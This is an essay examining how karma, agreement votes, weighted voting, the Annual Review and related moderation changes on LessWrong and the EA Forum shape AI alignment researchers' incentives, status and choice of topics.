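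A defender replied that there are legitimate reasons to expect no blatant evidence until it is too late, which is why the risk is so serious. On that view, theorists are bound to fail if critics demand early tests. Turner answered that a theory that allows almost anything to happen beforehand should lose credibility to one that makes sharper predictions. It is hard to tell from outside whether a field ignored evidence to protect its status or had little evidence to study, because either would produce a lot of untested theory.

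Turner's complaint was about status in general, and karma is only one source of it. But one participant blamed the site's design, saying that displaying signs of social agreement made truth-seeking harder. A researcher who had debated with Turner thought that private conversation was the only good medium for these disputes, but that LessWrong still sometimes rewarded nuance, while Twitter mostly rewarded low-effort attacks.

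Turner has also described how, in early 2022, he took about two weeks to abandon an entire view of alignment that he had built up over four years. Pope's arguments persuaded him, mostly in comments on shared Google documents, which earn no karma. One case can't settle what usually redirects research, but it shows that a colleague's argument can do it quickly without votes.

Steven Byrnes thinks researchers should basically not care about karma. He prefers to judge a post by whether his former self would have learned a lot from it or whether it makes real progress on a long-term project he cares about, and he is proud of several posts with very low scores. His quick posts tend to outscore the ones he spends a month on. He knows this, but still does month-long projects because they advance his research.

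Someone replied that authors reasonably care how many people read their work, and karma affects that a lot. A researcher who follows Byrnes's advice and ignores the score may still not reach the people who could have used the result. The advice is also easier to follow for someone who already has readers and a research agenda than for a newcomer still looking for both.

Dai argued that the forum's influence on research could be good. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he wrote that his best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums. Wanting to comment on a post showed him what background knowledge he lacked, and the fear of asking a stupid question gave him a reason to learn it. Following many threads at once also helped him combine other people's partial ideas. His example was updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice in which an agent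 picks the best overall policy in advance instead of recalculating after each new observation.

He also described a time when the forum changed what he worked on. He hadn't been following research on counterfactual oracles, which are proposed AI systems that answer questions without being influenced by the effects of their answers. Then a contest on the subject caught his attention, and he read the latest posts so that he could enter. Dai was glad of the result. This is the clearest case here of a forum incentive drawing a researcher to a topic, although the incentive was a contest rather than karma.

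One reply to Dai raised a different kind of distortion. The commenter argued that in many fields ideas are common, and the most useful work is showing that one holds up, which often takes long solitary effort that doesn't fit into a comment or post. Settling a city's population, for example, takes a census rather than a forum debate. The commenter still thought forum participation was the better strategy for alignment, which seemed to them to lack ideas more than papers, and Dai agreed that his recommendation wasn't for everyone. But if alignment needs tested results more than ideas, forums could lead researchers to favor armchair reasoning because it fits in a comment, even if the voting were perfectly accurate.

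### Funders and employers

Karma would matter much more if money or jobs depended on it. The EA Forum user who had hidden karma from view compared it as a signal to Facebook likes, and warned that it could do harm if people used it to evaluate projects or make other important decisions. The user didn't name any funder or employer that did this. In 2019 Dai didn't know of any organisation that explicitly supported researchers in spending much of their time commenting on forums. He thought perhaps some should, and should reward those who did it well with money or status.

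Karma could still help a career indirectly, by making someone known. One frequent commenter described meeting an effective altruist from the Czech Republic who had probably read more of the commenter's writing than of William MacAskill's, a founder of the movement, because the commenter posted so much. The commenter suspected that an online following could bring more total influence than an academic career, since hardly anyone reads most academic papers. If an employer already knows an applicant's posts, karma may have helped the applicant even if the employer never checked the score.

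The pressure to stand out has probably grown. In the 2025 discussion of writers who had left, one alignment researcher described LessWrong as a de facto academic journal for AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that admission is now almost as competitive as Harvard's. Applicants therefore have good reason to want a well-received post to show. But they also have to impress particular mentors, who may judge a technical post quite differently from the site's voters. A direct test would be to ask mentors whether a post's karma had ever affected whom they chose, and applicants whether they had picked a topic with karma in mind.

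## What moderators changed, and whether it helped

Moderators decide what readers vote on, where posts appear and how much each vote counts, though they have little control over what researchers choose to study. Since 2022 they have added a new kind of vote and moved some posts around the page, but they have kept the rule that gives high-karma users heavier votes.

### Agreement votes

A reader with only one vote who admires a comment but thinks it is wrong has to choose which opinion to express. If most readers vote on whether they agree, people earn karma for writing what the audience already believes. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, began testing ways to avoid this in early 2022.

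One trial, in an open thread for general discussion, let readers do more than cast the usual vote on a comment. They could also add four emoji reactions and rate the comment on four scales: whether it was true, whether it hit the mark, whether it was clear, and whether its writer was seeking truth or conflict. The designer hoped that seeing these options would teach people what makes a good comment, even if they rarely used them. Several readers found the system too much work. One counted nine decisions per comment instead of one, and another kept hitting the wrong button on a phone. But another reader thought it would help newcomers, who usually get too few votes and replies to learn from.

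Lightcone tried a simpler version on more than 15 threads, then put it on all new comment threads in June 2022. Readers now vote separately on karma and agreement. Agreement votes affect neither the author's karma nor the order of the comments, because otherwise people could gain points and attention by saying uncontroversial things. One user disliked this because they had always based their vote on how glad they were to see a comment multiplied by how much they agreed with it, and thought the result was a better guide to what others should read.

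The EA Forum followed about two months later. Its team had planned to let authors opt in first, but that test went slowly and the results on LessWrong looked good. When one user there said they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it, another replied that they had just done that with this comment.

The sceptical user still expected to cast both votes the same way in the vast majority of cases. A LessWrong reader had predicted much the same at the launch and offered to bet on it, and other users later found that karma and agreement usually did go together. That doesn't show the change failed, because good comments are more likely to be right, so the two scores should rise together even if readers judge them separately. The useful cases are comments with high karma and low agreement, because agreement can't explain their karma. One user liked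 these comments enough to ask for a way to search for them.

The agreement score may also have discouraged some of the dissenters it was meant to protect. One writer said that seeing +8 for karma and −9 for agreement made them want to leave the site, although ordinary downvotes didn't. They had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true, and feared that "disagree" votes would mostly signal to people that they didn't belong.

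Neither site put agreement votes on posts at first, because a post usually makes many claims. Suppose readers of Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone could have voted on whether the risk of extinction is at least 50%. Many readers might agree with that while rejecting much of the list, but a visitor who saw the high score would think those readers had endorsed the whole list.

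The EA Forum's team gave a similar reason for not having agree and disagree reactions on posts in *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions*. Readers answered that people were downvoting posts they disagreed with, and that many posts argue for a single conclusion, which is easy to agree or disagree with. The team changed its mind, and *Forum update 10 new features Oct 2023* (2023) announced anonymous agree and disagree reactions on posts.

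LessWrong has not added agreement votes to posts. In a discussion after MIRI's 2025 book on the danger of AI, a team member still thought they would be pretty bad, so the site has probably gone through 2026 without them. A critic replied that readers reduce posts to "yay" or "boo" anyway, and that a separate button would at least keep some of this out of karma. Many posts appear on both sites, so this can be tested. If the critic is right, controversial posts should have earned more karma on the EA Forum, relative to LessWrong, after October 2023 than before.

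The EA Forum has also tried to make the karma vote clearer. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), the team changed the question beside it from "How much do you like this overall?" to "Is this a valuable contribution?" It also stopped counting people who only left a reaction as voters, because a comment with three votes and 1 karma looked as if someone had downvoted it.

### Community posts

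Agreement votes don't help a specialist post that few people feel able to vote on. The EA Forum tried to fix that problem in February 2023, after its team worked out why Community posts dominated the year's top ten. The Forum moved Community posts lower on the Frontpage, into their own section that showed three at a time, and removed their comments from the recent discussion feed. Only moderators could add or remove the Community tag, because authors now had a reason to avoid it.

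About a month later, Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) judged the test a success in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*. Feedback from at least 20 interviews and 45 survey responses was overwhelmingly positive. Engagement with Community posts had fallen by 8%, but engagement with the whole forum had fallen by 7%, so their share of it had dropped by only about 1%. Community posts were still among the most viewed, and one about a TIME magazine article had 159 comments, although some users had feared that the section would hide conversations the movement needed to have.

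One reader pointed out that these figures can't show what effect the section had, because no group of users kept the old page. Another reader, Ben Millwood, noticed that people liked the change because it kept them away from discussions they regretted joining, yet the time spent on those discussions had hardly gone down. The interviews are evidence that users felt happier, but weaker evidence that specialist posts found more readers. The team called the section a sort of bandage and then collapsed it by default, which may have had a larger effect than the original move.

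A Community post still earns full karma for every vote it gets. One commenter had warned that, because of this, changing the Frontpage would have a limited effect on authors, and suggested changing how much votes count. Under that proposal, an upvote worth 2 might add only 1.33 to a Community post and a strong vote worth 6 might add 4, while votes on neglected subjects could count for more than usual. Someone else proposed leaving Community karma out of users' totals. But a careful critique of an effective altruism organisation can take as much work as a research paper, and some users thought its author should get the credit.

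Changing the karma would also make the label more important, and people already argue about which posts should get it. One user complained that an opinion piece saying AI safety was training too many researchers had gone into the Community section, while a grant-maker's post calling for more work to build the field had not. If that is right, the section made one side of a debate about alignment careers more visible than the other. A former member of the forum's team has since agreed that the boundary is fuzzy, but thinks the section is probably still worth having.

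The team also set up subforums for specialists in bioethics, software development, effective giving and forecasting. People hardly used them, and most of what they posted there also went on the Frontpage. The forum had a little under 10,000 monthly users, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented, which may have been too few to split among subforums. The team closed the subforums in early 2023.

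A more direct remedy is for moderators to pick posts by hand. The EA Forum began doing this in 2022, partly to draw attention to good posts with dull titles or unlucky timing, and *The Featured page* later extended it to most of an experimental homepage. A moderator can recognise a useful technical post that only twelve people have voted on. But authors then depend on the moderators' taste, and there are far fewer moderators than voters.

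### The Annual Review

LessWrong's main remedy for hasty votes is the Annual Review, in which users evaluate posts again later. Posts from 2023, for example, entered the review at the end of 2024, by which time readers could see which ideas they still used. The site displays the top fifty or so posts prominently for a year, and in some years the team has also paid prizes to authors and to people who wrote good reviews.

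A reward that comes a year later may do little to influence what someone writes today, so LessWrong encourages prediction markets on the results of its annual review. People trade shares that pay out if a post makes the top fifty, and the price serves as an estimate of its chances. If a dry technical post has only 40 karma but traders give it a 60% chance, the author gets some recognition straight away, and readers learn that the post may be better than its score suggests. Anyone who thinks traders have underrated a post can try to profit by buying its shares.

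The prediction market can work only as well as the Review does, because traders make money by predicting what Review voters will like, even if the voters are wrong about a post's research value. A year is also a short time in which to judge alignment theory that nobody can test yet.

At the end of 2025, Lightcone recommended the posts forecast to win the 2025 Review to potential donors as a sample of the site's good work. It also admitted it had little new evidence on whether LessWrong causes intellectual progress. It is easier to check whether the prediction markets help, because enough of them have closed to compare early prices with the results and see whether traders knew anything that karma didn't already show.

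### Weighted votes

Critics say weighted votes entrench the majority's views, because authors who please the regulars gain voting power and use it to upvote similar work. Dissenters lose visibility and influence, and some leave, so a poll of the remaining users will make the system look more popular than it is.

One EA Forum user illustrated the problem with two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. If every vote counted the same, the larger faction's comments would get about twice as much karma. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, the larger faction's votes would soon be worth twice as much, so its comments would get four times as much karma, then eight times, then sixteen.

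The actual weights grow much more slowly. Suppose everyone votes strongly, and members of the larger faction have 10,000 karma each while the others have 5,000. Their votes are worth 9 and 8, so the ratio is

(67 × 9) ÷ (33 × 8) = 603 ÷ 264 ≈ 2.3

compared with about 2.0 under equal votes. If the smaller faction's karma fell far enough behind to reduce its votes to 7, the ratio would be 2.6. Most of the larger faction's advantage comes from having more people, and equal votes wouldn't change that.

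Vote weights can still decide whether a comment stays visible, and they also give users a reason to downvote opponents, who lose voting power as a result. One user said this happened to them: after they argued against other people's views, somebody downvoted their older posts. The EA Forum bans mass downvoting, but administrators normally can't see who voted for what and check only when they suspect abuse, so a few partisan votes would probably escape notice.

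Defenders say that weighted votes make the forum possible to moderate, because experienced users can quickly hide spam and abuse, and fake accounts start with little power. One defender usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero, and thought that people with high karma generally had good taste. A critic replied that volunteers moderate a busier Reddit forum about Excel without weighted votes. But the Excel forum probably never has to deal with anything like the collapse of FTX, and the defence may matter more now that AI can produce text in bulk. Lightcone reported that new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI writing.

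Another defender pointed out that the EA Forum's highest-karma users include both staff of its major institutions and some of those institutions' fiercest critics. If these users vote differently from one another, giving them all extra voting weight doesn't necessarily favour one view. One sceptic thought high-karma users were still too quick to upvote shallow or dramatic posts, but conceded that the typical user might be worse.

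The sites' teams could resolve much of this with their own voting records. They could recalculate every score with equal votes and list the posts and comments whose ranking changed most. Specialists who didn't know either score could then judge which ranking was better. To assess moderation, the teams could examine the comments that weighted votes hid but equal votes would have left visible. The defenders have a strong case if most of these were spam or abuse, but the critics do if many were reasonable dissent. The teams could also check whether newcomers whose dissenting comments fell below zero were less likely to return than newcomers whose similar comments stayed at zero or just above.

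One EA Forum user suggested a smaller change, which was to count no more than a third of the votes on each side as strong. In the earlier example, where three strong downvotes outweighed nine normal upvotes, two of the downvotes would count for only 2 points each, and the comment would score +5 instead of −6. Experienced users would keep some extra influence, but three of them could not overrule nine others as easily.

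### EigenKarma

In 2023 a group of volunteers proposed getting rid of the shared score altogether. In their prototype, EigenKarma, each reader sees scores based on the people that reader trusts. When you upvote someone, the software records a little trust in them, and then a smaller amount in the people they have upvoted. In simplified form,

your score for Carol = the sum, over everyone you trust, of your trust in them × their upvotes for Carol

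If you trust Ann at 1 and Ben at 0.2, and each has upvoted Carol ten times, Carol's score for you is 10 + 2 = 12. Someone who trusts only Ben, also at 0.2, sees a score of 2. A million upvotes from fake accounts add nothing to the score you see unless somebody in your network has upvoted those accounts, and the same is true for the other person.

This would suit a field with several small specialties. A grant-maker could start from a few researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and see which applicants they rate highly. General readers wouldn't affect those scores, so a technical post wouldn't need to please them.

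EigenKarma risks showing each group only what it already likes. Newcomers would also struggle, since nobody trusts them yet. The system treats an upvote for somebody's writing as trust in their judgment, and one reader said they would hesitate to upvote an excellent point from a person with terrible taste. Privacy is another problem, because anyone could open a new account, upvote one person and get a fairly good picture of whom that person trusts.

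The developers tried EigenKarma in a few communities, including Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and sought $75,000 for a year of full-time work. These trials could have shown whether people found the scores useful, but not what would happen on a site where thousands of readers arrive without knowing whom to trust, because the participants were a small group of volunteers.

### Rewards for criticism

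Criticism is hard to reward with any kind of karma. When LessWrong's moderators banned a prolific critic in 2025, Wei Dai argued that critics have little to gain, because readers soon forget a bad post along with the comment that refuted it, while a mistaken criticism stays under a post that remains popular. Dai expected the ban to make criticism rarer rather than better.

A member of the LessWrong team largely accepted this account of comments but expected the ban to have the opposite effect. They thought that hostile exchanges drive away good critics and that careful criticism already earns status on much of the site. They cited the Annual Review and the Frontpage's list of popular comments, where a critique can now get more attention than the post it attacks. They also encouraged critics to turn their best comments into posts. An earlier attempt to let two people publish a debate as a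 post had been less successful because debates were hard to arrange and read.

One commenter backed this up from experience. They had earned 70 karma for a critical comment that took about an hour, and their other critiques had brought useful replies and even a bounty offer. But they were evidently good at critiquing, and their experience is weak evidence about critics who had already given up.

The same worry came up after MIRI's book. A commenter said that more than one excellent critic of pessimism about AI had cut back on writing for LessWrong because it was gruelling and unrewarding. They thought the site demanded less rigour and politeness from prominent pessimists than from their opponents. A member of the site's team agreed that, by default, dissenters would tend to leave. The team tried to moderate critics of AI risk more leniently and to favour new authors when choosing posts to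 promote, but the team member said these efforts didn't do a huge amount and asked for suggestions.

Lightcone was similarly cautious in its public appeal to donors at the end of 2025. It repeated an assessment from the year before that LessWrong still had flame wars and tribal dynamics, and that it was hard to tell how well its efforts against them had worked.
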